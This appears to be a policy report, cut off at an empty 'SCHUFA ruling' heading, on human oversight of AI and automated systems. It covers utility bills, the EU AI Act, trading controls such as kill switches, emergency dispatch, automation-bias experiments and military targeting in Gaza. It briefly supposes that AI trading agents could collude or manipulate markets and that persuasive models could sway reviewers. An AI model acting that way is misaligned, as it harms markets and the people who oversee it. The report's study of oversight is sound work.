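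The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an amended version of SB 1011 in April 2026. That version would have required the California Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards by 1 January 2028 for how the private electricity and gas companies it regulates use AI. The commission could have prohibited any AI model that would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. Publicly owned electric utilities would have had to adopt matching policies.

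Its conditions for human reviewers are more precise than those in most laws on the subject. Reviewers would need relevant expertise and enough time, information and data to evaluate the AI's output. They could reject or postpone the AI's proposals without repercussions. Utilities could not set workloads or performance targets that made refusal impractical, and they would have to employ enough reviewers to prevent understaffing from making approval "nominal". These conditions address the case of an operator who accepts every suggestion because there is no time to check them.

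The standards would have required human review and approval "of any AI system" that runs equipment without an approval step, puts its own recommendations into effect, or could foreseeably cause injury or an outage. Read literally, this wording requires a person to approve the system, not each of its actions. Engineers could then approve a battery controller and its limits once and let it respond to grid frequency by itself. The bill should have specified whether each action needed approval, because the controller could not have done its job if the commission had read the standards that way.

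Unions representing utility workers sponsored SB 1011, partly to protect their members' jobs. Its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, Burbank Water and Power and two associations of public utilities. They objected mainly to the bill's definitions and its rules on automated decisions. McNerney's amendments replaced most of that text, and many opponents were still studying the new version in April. The bill then passed committee votes of 7 to 2 and 5 to 2, according to LegiScan, but McNerney shelved it at the end of May.

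The bill would not have covered water or telecommunications, although the same commission also regulates California's private water and phone companies. A later bill could extend the standards to those companies by adding a few words.

### The EU AI Act

Of these measures, only the European Union's is a binding law that requires human oversight of AI in infrastructure, but the requirement has not taken effect yet. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which for infrastructure means AI used as a safety component.

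Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the article requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint these overseers.

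Nobody has to approve each action, an arrangement that *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classes as a human on the loop. The paper argues that a well-run version may protect people better than requiring a human in every decision. This is plausible for infrastructure, since one engineer who has studied a pump controller and can stop it offers more protection than ten who approve its commands without reading them. The approach also suits fast functions, because the supplier need only enable oversight as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

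*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. An overseer can't easily reverse an agent's output if the agent has already acted on it twenty times. In a waterworks, this problem is much larger if the agent can log in to any computer on the site than if it can only change a few settings within fixed ranges.

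#### What counts as a safety component

The Act treats a component as a "safety component" if its purpose is to protect health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the supplier determines the purpose. A preamble to the amendment excludes systems intended only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance. A company could therefore argue that software that runs a power grid does not meet the first test because it is intended to cut costs. The software would still meet the second test if its failure could black out a hospital.

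The preamble to the original Act adds that safety components of infrastructure are systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function. An AI alarm that monitors a pump fits this description, but an AI system that runs the pump may not, because the pump would stop without it. If regulators follow that wording, the oversight duty could exclude AI systems that the infrastructure needs in order to function.

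The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to qualify. AI that only informs, supports or optimises does not qualify, and neither does AI used only for cybersecurity.

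The examples for electricity produce odd results. Cameras and radar that use AI to guard a site's perimeter are high-risk, but software that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand is not. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction in this software "can affect grid stability" and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link between the software and the harm. A supplier would also have trouble distinguishing a system that looks for anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns, which is high-risk, from one that warns the control room of a coming outage, which is not.

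The guidelines treat both an AI pressure sensor in the drinking-water network and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk. Because the Act refers to the *supply* of water, AI in a sewage works that could pollute only a river seems to fall outside this category.

Telecommunications gets much less protection. The clearest example of a covered system in digital infrastructure is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. The guidelines exclude AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages its fault reports. Optimising a network can include routing traffic, so an AI system that could cut off a region's phones might not be subject to any oversight duty under this category. A regulator could still apply the second test, on the grounds that such a failure would endanger people who need an ambulance. The final text could resolve this, since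 the guidelines are a draft that the Commission wrote before the July amendment.

#### Who has to comply, and when

Even a safety component is covered only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a government has designated under the EU's 2022 directive on critical infrastructure. According to McCann FitzGerald, the same product isn't covered when anyone else uses it. A small town's waterworks might run the same pressure software as a capital city's without any duty to oversee it. Critical entities don't have to tell suppliers about their status, though they can ask for a compliant product when they buy.

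The Act also excludes AI that armed forces or others use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A navy could use AI to run the power supply of its own base and have no obligations under the Act. A public utility that used AI to supply both the base and the nearby town could not rely on the exclusion, because that use would not be exclusively military.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so the July amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028.

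Systems already on the market have a further exemption. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before December 2027, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and avoid significant changes. Public authorities that use older systems must comply by 2 August 2030. This deadline may cover many city waterworks, but it does not apply to private operators. It is unclear whether retraining a system on new data would count as a significant design change. Regulators should probably treat it as one whenever the system's behaviour changes enough to need new tests.

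### Guidance on AI in industrial control

American operators outside Montana have advice but no law like Europe's. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers.

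The agencies advise operators to understand the particular risks of AI before they install it, and to consider whether a simpler tool would work. They say people should stay responsible for safety and take part in important decisions, and that operators should build in fail-safes so that a plant can keep running or stop safely if the AI fails. They advise against using large language models for safety decisions in industrial control. They also recommend designs that send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI permanent access to that network.

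That last recommendation may protect a plant better than a human approver can. If software can read a pump's pressure but has no connection through which to change its speed, it cannot act without a person, however persuasive or badly compromised it is. An inspector can also check a cable or a network setting more easily than an operator's attention. However, such a system can't help with functions whose whole benefit comes from acting within seconds.

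The guidance applies equally to electricity, water, and a phone company's power, cooling and other physical plant. It is less useful for routing calls and data, which is not usually considered industrial control. It is voluntary everywhere, though a court might consult it when deciding whether a utility had been careless.

### What applies to each network

The table shows what each measure demands, including those that never became law.

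| Measure | Electricity | Water | Telecommunications | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, as introduced | Ability to end AI control, and a tested fallback | Same | Same | Replaced before passage |
| Montana, as enacted | A written risk policy | Same | Same, but "networking" technology is exempt | In force |
| SB 833 | Approval or periodic review in state agencies | Same, but not in city waterworks | Same, but not in phone companies | Held in committee |
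| SB 1011 | Standards for human review | Nothing | Nothing | Inactive |
| EU AI Act | Oversight of safety components at critical entities | Same, for water supply | Same, but network optimisation is excluded | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Allied guidance | Voluntary advice | Voluntary advice | Voluntary advice, mainly for physical plant | Published |

None of these measures currently requires private water companies in California, or phone companies anywhere in the United States, to keep a human in control of their AI. Telecommunications is the least covered of the three sectors, even in the proposals, and a failure in Canada shows why this is a mistake.

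On 8 July 2022, engineers at Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone companies, removed a filter from its routers during a planned upgrade. The resulting flood of routing data overwhelmed the core of the network, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many of them for about a day. Some could not call emergency services. The engineers struggled to repair the fault because their access depended on the failed network.

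Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the failure for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high-risk. After the early stages went well, an algorithm lowered the rating to "low", and the change went ahead without the scrutiny a high rating would have brought. People carried out every step, so a rule that only required a human in the loop would have changed nothing. A useful rule for phone networks would require an engineer to approve every change to the core, whatever risk rating the software gives it, and would ensure that the engineer has the time and information to refuse. The company would also have to try the change on a small part of the network first and keep a separate connection for undoing it.

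## Financial markets and emergency services

Software chooses the price, size and timing of most orders that reach a stock exchange, and no person approves them. The law sets numerical limits on this software and requires a way to stop it. Emergency services use software more cautiously, to rank calls and suggest which ambulance to send, and a person usually makes the decision. Delay is harmful in both sectors, but in an emergency the caller can die during a few minutes' wait for approval.

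### The controls on an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. Its broker's software divides the order into thousands of smaller ones and sends them to exchanges over the day. Before sending each one, the broker's system checks it against limits that staff set in advance. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lists five such pre-trade limits. A price collar rejects an order that is too far from the current price. Three caps limit the value of an order, the number of shares in it, and the number of messages the firm can send. The fifth, a throttle, works much like a human authorisation that expires, because it disables a strategy after a set number of runs until a member of staff switches it back on.

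ESMA requires firms to have hard blocks, which stop an order. A trader can't get round a hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order up. ESMA only recommends soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can dismiss.

In an accident at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022, hard blocks stopped far more of a mistaken order than the trader's own check of the warnings did. The trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed it. The bank's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices briefly plunged, especially in the Nordic countries.

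ESMA says the EU's rules on algorithmic trading apply if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a trader must authorise it. It expects some firms to argue that this authorisation makes their trading non-algorithmic, and it rejects that argument. Software that only points out an opportunity to a trader is exempt, as long as a computer doesn't then carry out the trade. Drafters of infrastructure laws could copy this test. On a power grid, it would cover a program that chooses which breaker to open, even if an operator clicks to confirm.

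In the United States, the market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to block erroneous orders and any that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, according to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). This requirement is meant to stop brokers from leaving the checks to a customer who wants to trade quickly. Some brokers still hand the checks to someone else. *Market Access Rule*, from the American brokers' self-regulator FINRA, criticises firms that let an exchange set their financial limits.

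If the limits fail, a firm must be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses, under the EU rules on *Resilience of Trading Systems*, which Britain has kept. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Exchanges need their own version of this "kill functionality". The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires an exchange to use it when a member can't delete its own orders, when erroneous duplicates fill the order book, or after a suspension. However, cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and an algorithm that trades at the current price may leave almost nothing to cancel.

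Circuit breakers are the last defence against faulty trading algorithms. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. At 20 per cent they close until the next morning. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price leaves a set band. These halts work even if nobody has identified the faulty algorithm, but they start only after prices have moved.

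### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The fullest account of its failure on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits parent orders into child orders and sends them out. From 27 July, it installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no second technician checked. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested the function. Any flagged order that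 reached the eighth server would therefore start Power Peg, which would send child orders without stopping.

The morning went as follows:

- **8:01:** Knight's system began to send staff automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30:** The market opened and the eighth server began flooding it with orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account.
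- **The next 45 minutes:** Technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.
- **About 10:15:** The orders stopped.

The router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading in them.

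Knight's staff had the ability and authority to disconnect the router at any moment, but they didn't know which part was faulty and had no procedure for acting without that knowledge. Their main monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The internal account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic $2 million limit would have tripped in about one second.

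The SEC concluded that technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the router would also have stopped customers' genuine orders, which may be why the technicians tried to repair it while it was running. A useful instruction would name the person who decides, set a trigger such as a breached position limit, and require staff to disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault. The European duty to trace each order to an algorithm would have led staff to the router, though probably not to the eighth server. A more direct remedy, in ESMA's guidance, is to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order.

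The market access rule already applied to Knight, and its compliance department had concluded that the firm complied. The chief executive had signed the yearly certificate, but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), far less than the accident itself had cost.

### What regulators say about AI agents

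Knight's software followed fixed rules, and engineers could explain afterwards exactly why it failed. Central banks now worry about AI agents whose decisions are harder to trace. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). But in November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

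In June, Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference of central bankers that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) called this a break with years of insistence that the existing frameworks were enough. Breeden also raised the idea of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, according to Popowicz (2026) in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

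US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November of herd-like trading and of self-learning algorithms that could manipulate markets. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system. Their worries included cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a broad fall in share prices if AI earnings slowed, so the figure does not measure concern about trading agents.

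Firms still give their agents little freedom. In a British survey published in October 2026, 80 per cent of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled. About 46 per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent allowed broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee thinks firms have so far made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research.

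### Whether the old limits fit systems that learn

A price collar checks the order and not the reasoning behind it, so it works equally well whether a hand-written rule or a trained model placed the order. Pre-trade limits such as this therefore suit AI better than most rules legislators have proposed for infrastructure. They would have stopped Knight's router whatever kind of software it ran.

Testing rules are a poorer fit for trading models that are retrained often. Firms must test an algorithm again after a material change, and ESMA says retraining should prompt them to consider a new test. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. A fund that retrains its model every night would have to test it every night or show that the change was too small to matter. The yearly review that EU rules require could describe a model that the firm stopped using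 months ago. One answer is to freeze the model between tests, though the fund would lose some of the adaptability it wanted.

ESMA treats AI trading as outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, so the Act's oversight duties don't apply to it. Nearly all the legal limits on AI trading therefore come from older trading rules.

Those rules mostly apply to one firm at a time, whereas herding involves many firms. Suppose 50 funds use similar models, and each has a limit of £100 million on the government bonds it may sell in an hour. If the same news makes every model sell, the funds could sell £5 billion of bonds in an hour without any of them breaking its limit. The Financial Policy Committee similarly warns that harm is possible even where each system works as intended. Collusion could also pass every check, because each quote would look normal on its own. Two learning systems might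 settle on a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, without exchanging a message, after each learns that undercutting the other leads to a price war.

A market-wide kill switch for AI would address herding, but it could make a crash worse. If AI agents placed 60 per cent of the buy orders in a falling market, switching off only the agents would leave the remaining sellers with only 40 per cent of the buy orders. Halting all trading avoids this, but investors who need cash then can't sell. Regulators would also have to know in advance which orders came from AI. The European duty to identify the algorithm behind each order would help, but an exchange would need that information as the orders arrived. Before choosing a design, the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements to test how agents behave as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

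Personal accountability is the other main tool. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) planned to hold bosses responsible for AI agents under its existing regime for senior managers, as its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, explained in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). This gives a bank a strong reason to control its own agents, but it does much less to prevent a crash that 50 banks cause together, because each manager can show that their bank's agent stayed within its limits. The FCA accepts in *The Mills Review* that as firms and customers delegate more, risks shift from single firms towards the whole system.

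### Agents that move money

Barr warned that banks may be unable to confirm that a payment agent acting in a customer's account has the customer's permission. Breeden listed other unresolved questions, including how a customer consents to a series of payments and who bears the loss when one is wrong.

A payment authorisation could set precise limits. For example, a shopper might allow an agent to spend up to £150 a week at one supermarket until the end of the month, and the bank would refuse any other payment the agent attempted. The bank should enforce these limits rather than the agent, because an agent that misreads its instructions may also misread its limits. Revoking the permission would stop future payments but might not recover money already sent, since many instant payments are final within seconds.

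AI agents that move deposits could cause a bank to fail even if every customer has authorized them. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of them using phones and computers, withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. Agents that watch interest rates and news could move deposits even faster. Regulators could require a delay of a few hours on large automated transfers when a bank is under strain. This would give the authorities time to act, but it would hurt customers who urgently needed their money.

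### Calls, dispatch and public alerts

In emergency call centres, AI transcribes and translates calls, and some systems detect possible signs of a particular emergency, such as cardiac arrest. Some American centres use AI voice agents on their non-emergency lines and transfer callers who need urgent help. Dispatch software estimates travel times and suggests which vehicle to send. In California, AI searches camera images for smoke and alerts fire command centres, where staff check the images. Earthquake warning systems are the most autonomous, because they detect the first waves and send messages to phones within seconds, before the strongest shaking arrives. Most of these systems use fixed algorithms.

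The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, sets dispatch priorities, or triages emergency patients. This category is broader than the one for power and water, because the system doesn't have to be a safety component and its user doesn't have to be a designated critical entity. The oversight duties begin in December 2027. A transcription tool would probably be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The category doesn't mention public warnings, so an AI system that decides whether to warn a town about a flood may not be covered.

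Legal limits on AI in the United States cover little of this area. California's SB 833 would have applied to emergency centres run by state agencies, but cities and counties run most emergency centres.

### Evidence on errors and delays

The best-known failure of automated dispatch, at the London Ambulance Service in October 1992, did not involve AI. The service introduced software that tracked ambulances and assigned them to calls, but the software lost track of many of them. It sometimes sent two ambulances to one patient while others waited, and people who had waited too long called again, which added to the load. Warnings piled up until they scrolled off the operators' screens. Staff returned to a partly manual method the next day. Newspapers blamed the delays for 20 to 30 deaths, but the official inquiry noted that no coroner had attributed a death to a late ambulance.

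A team led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg ran a machine-learning system on recordings of 108,607 calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software detected 84 per cent of the arrests, while the call handlers had detected 73 per cent. Its median detection time was 44 seconds, ten seconds faster than the handlers'. It also raised more false alarms, about 2,900 over the year compared with about 1,300 for the handlers.

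In a later randomised trial, the same group showed the software's alerts to some handlers and not to others. Handlers recognised 93 per cent of the arrests with the alerts and 91 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 654 of the software's 5,242 alerts were real arrests. The effect may have been small partly because of how handlers treat a machine's ranking, but they were also already recognising most of these arrests. The trial measured how often handlers recognised arrests in calls the software had flagged, so it can't show what would happen if software acted alone.

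Public alert systems can send false warnings as well as miss real threats. On 13 January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile. Like Knight, the agency had no plan for stopping a mistake. It had no message ready for withdrawing an alert, which is partly why the correction took 38 minutes.

Google's earthquake warning system badly underestimated the first earthquake to hit Turkey on 6 February 2023, which had a magnitude of 7.8, and sent its most urgent alert to only 469 phones. Google later told the BBC that about 10 million people could have received that alert. An operator could not have corrected the estimate in time, but better algorithms could have. When Google's researchers reran the event on a revised version of the system, it sent 10 million urgent alerts.

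### Sending help and refusing it

A ban on autonomous command would require a person to approve every dispatch. This might add a few seconds on a quiet night, but it could add minutes during a storm or a terrorist attack, when every handler is busy. In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without resuscitation or a defibrillator, so a two-minute wait for approval would do serious harm. The ban would also make earthquake warning services useless.

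Sending an ambulance by mistake is usually easy to correct. The software can send one at once while a handler continues the call, and the handler, acting as a human on the loop, can recall it if the caller only has a cold. A mistaken refusal is harder to notice because there is no vehicle on the road to recall, and the caller may wait, believing that help is coming. The same is true when software moves a call from the top of the queue to the bottom without alerting anyone.

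The Copenhagen figures support different rules for raising and lowering a call's priority. The software alone would have missed about 146 of the 918 cardiac arrests, while the handlers missed about 252. If either could trigger the highest response, only the arrests that both missed would go unrecognised. That would be about 40 if their mistakes were independent. They probably weren't, since an unclear call is hard for both, but the total could not have exceeded 146. Software should therefore be free to raise a call's priority, but should need a trained person's agreement to lower it or refuse help. If nobody is available to agree, the call should keep its higher priority.

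The objection to this rule is that ambulances are scarce. Under the rule, the software's false alarms would add up to eight urgent responses a day in Copenhagen, though many of those callers would be seriously ill anyway. When only one ambulance is left, sending it to one patient means refusing the next. Diverting an ambulance already on its way also amounts to refusing the patient it was first sent to.

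Operating limits can deal with much of this. In a district with 12 ambulances, software might dispatch them on its own for a fixed list of conditions as long as at least three remain free. Below that number, a dispatcher would choose between patients, and only a dispatcher could divert an ambulance already promised to someone. In a disaster, there may be too few dispatchers to make these decisions. The service would then need a priority order that doctors had approved beforehand, and staff would first check the calls that the software had ranked lowest.

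## When AI advice amounts to control

Software that only suggests which ambulance to send can still determine who gets one. If the dispatcher accepts every suggestion, patients get the same ambulances as they would if the software sent them itself. Many of the limits proposed for weapons and infrastructure depend on who gives the final command, so they don't cover such software. A limit could cover it by depending on how much the human's approval changes the outcome, but that is much harder to establish than who gave the command.

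### How a recommendation becomes a decision

A program that only gives advice can still make most of a decision by choosing which options to list. Suppose a storm has damaged a power grid, and a program offers the operator three ways to reroute the supply, out of what may be hundreds of possible switching plans. The operator can choose freely among the three, but if a safer plan isn't listed, the operator has to work it out alone while alarms are sounding.

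How often the advice arrives also matters. If the program sends a new plan every 30 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, four more plans arrive during each check, so an operator can keep up only by skipping checks.

A recommendation is also hard to refuse when the reviewer can't see the grounds for it, because they can only judge whether it looks odd. A president who receives an AI's conclusion about a missile attack without the sensor data has the same problem. Finally, refusing is often more work and riskier for the operator than accepting. Accepting may take one click, while refusing takes a written explanation and a call to a supervisor, and the operator takes the blame if the power goes out after a refusal.

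Chin and colleagues define control in terms of sensing, deciding and intervening. By that definition, advisory software that gathers the data and ranks the options does the sensing and much of the deciding, and the human does little more than intervene. They also argue that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a grid operator may no longer decide which breaker opens, while the utility's managers can still decide whether to use the software.

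### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to report, even when other evidence contradicts the machine. The best-known experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students used a simple flight simulator that produced 100 events needing a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and the gauges were always accurate.

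The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students obeyed it 65 per cent of the time. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on the same design, adds that only one student resisted all six wrong instructions and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent.

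Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had five other indicators to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Adding a second reviewer made no measurable difference when Skitka tested 144 more students, some alone and some in pairs. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so a less busy partner might have been more useful. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages also didn't help. Teaching students about automation bias beforehand did help, though they still followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

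Later experiments tested military decisions. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. An estimated 25 per cent of them changed their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 per cent of people who knew least about AI and 16 per cent of those who knew most.

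*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Because the AI's advice was wrong in only about half of the trials, the rates in those trials were roughly twice as high. This is encouraging evidence that training helps, although the cadets were also better at the task from the start.

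Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, so it seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

Even the public followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that Horowitz and Kahn's participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice.

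The "AI" in both aircraft experiments was only a description on a screen. A current language model can also generate arguments for its recommendation, which may make it more persuasive. In 2023, a team led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua came closer to testing this by giving management consultants GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for a business problem that it tended to get wrong. About 84 per cent of consultants without the model solved the problem, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. The model made consultants faster and better on tasks that suited it.

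Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but reviewers won't necessarily be better at spotting those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The crew believed the classification and fired. On 2 April, the Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

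In the Tornado's case, people decided to fire, but their screen showed a symbol for an incoming missile that didn't exist, and they had few ways to discover the error.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, an approach that would make sense under a heavy missile attack. During the invasion, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Even if the system mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, concluded that the crews had in practice handed control to the machine.

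### Targets in Gaza

The most disputed case involves Lavender, a program that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one of Abraham's sources said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", typically spending about "20 seconds" on each target and checking only that the target was male before authorising a bombing.

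According to Fortune (2024), the report also put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent, but its sources were unnamed and their claims unverified. If that figure is right, one in ten people on the list did not belong there. Checking the target's sex would have caught only the mistakes that involved women.

The IDF rejected this account in a written reply to the Guardian. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. The IDF denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one.

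A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation supports parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with Lavender told the *Post* that it scored how likely a person was to belong to a militant group, which contradicts the IDF's denial. But the *Post* also found that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation, and an intelligence official said an officer had to sign off on each one.

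The *Post* also found that the checks weakened as the war began. The IDF had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it reduced this to one. A soldier said some poorly trained troops had attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions. Another source said that at certain times it was enough that the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues cite the *Post*'s investigation to argue that reports of seconds-long review were probably wrong. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, since the same article describes attacks with no corroboration. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The most useful evidence would be logs showing when each officer opened a recommendation, what else they looked at, and when the approval came.

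The pace of target production is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts once found 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system called the Gospel produced 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, and no army could expand its number of experienced analysts that much. In Gault's *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (2026), Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that people trust such systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers usually are.

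### A thousand recommendations a day

A busy human reviewer may contribute little. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and two reviewers each work an eight-hour shift. If they never take a break, they have about 58 seconds for each recommendation. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, there are 50 mistakes a day. Reviewers who catch a fifth of them still approve the other 40, which would count as properly authorised under a law that required only human approval.

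The reviewers will also reject some good advice. If they reject 2 per cent of the 950 sound recommendations, they lose 19 good ones while stopping ten bad ones. That is worthwhile if the system recommends air strikes, but it may not be if the system recommends sending ambulances.

Giving each recommendation five minutes would take 83 hours a day and require 11 reviewers instead of two. They would probably catch more mistakes, though reviewers who see 19 sound recommendations for every bad one can easily stop checking.

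Better software may help more. If only 1 per cent of recommendations were wrong, there would be ten mistakes a day. Even if the reviewers became complacent and caught just one, nine would get through instead of 40. The public would be much safer, but almost entirely because of the software, so a regulator should not count the reviewers' approval as a serious safeguard.

### The SCHUFA ruling

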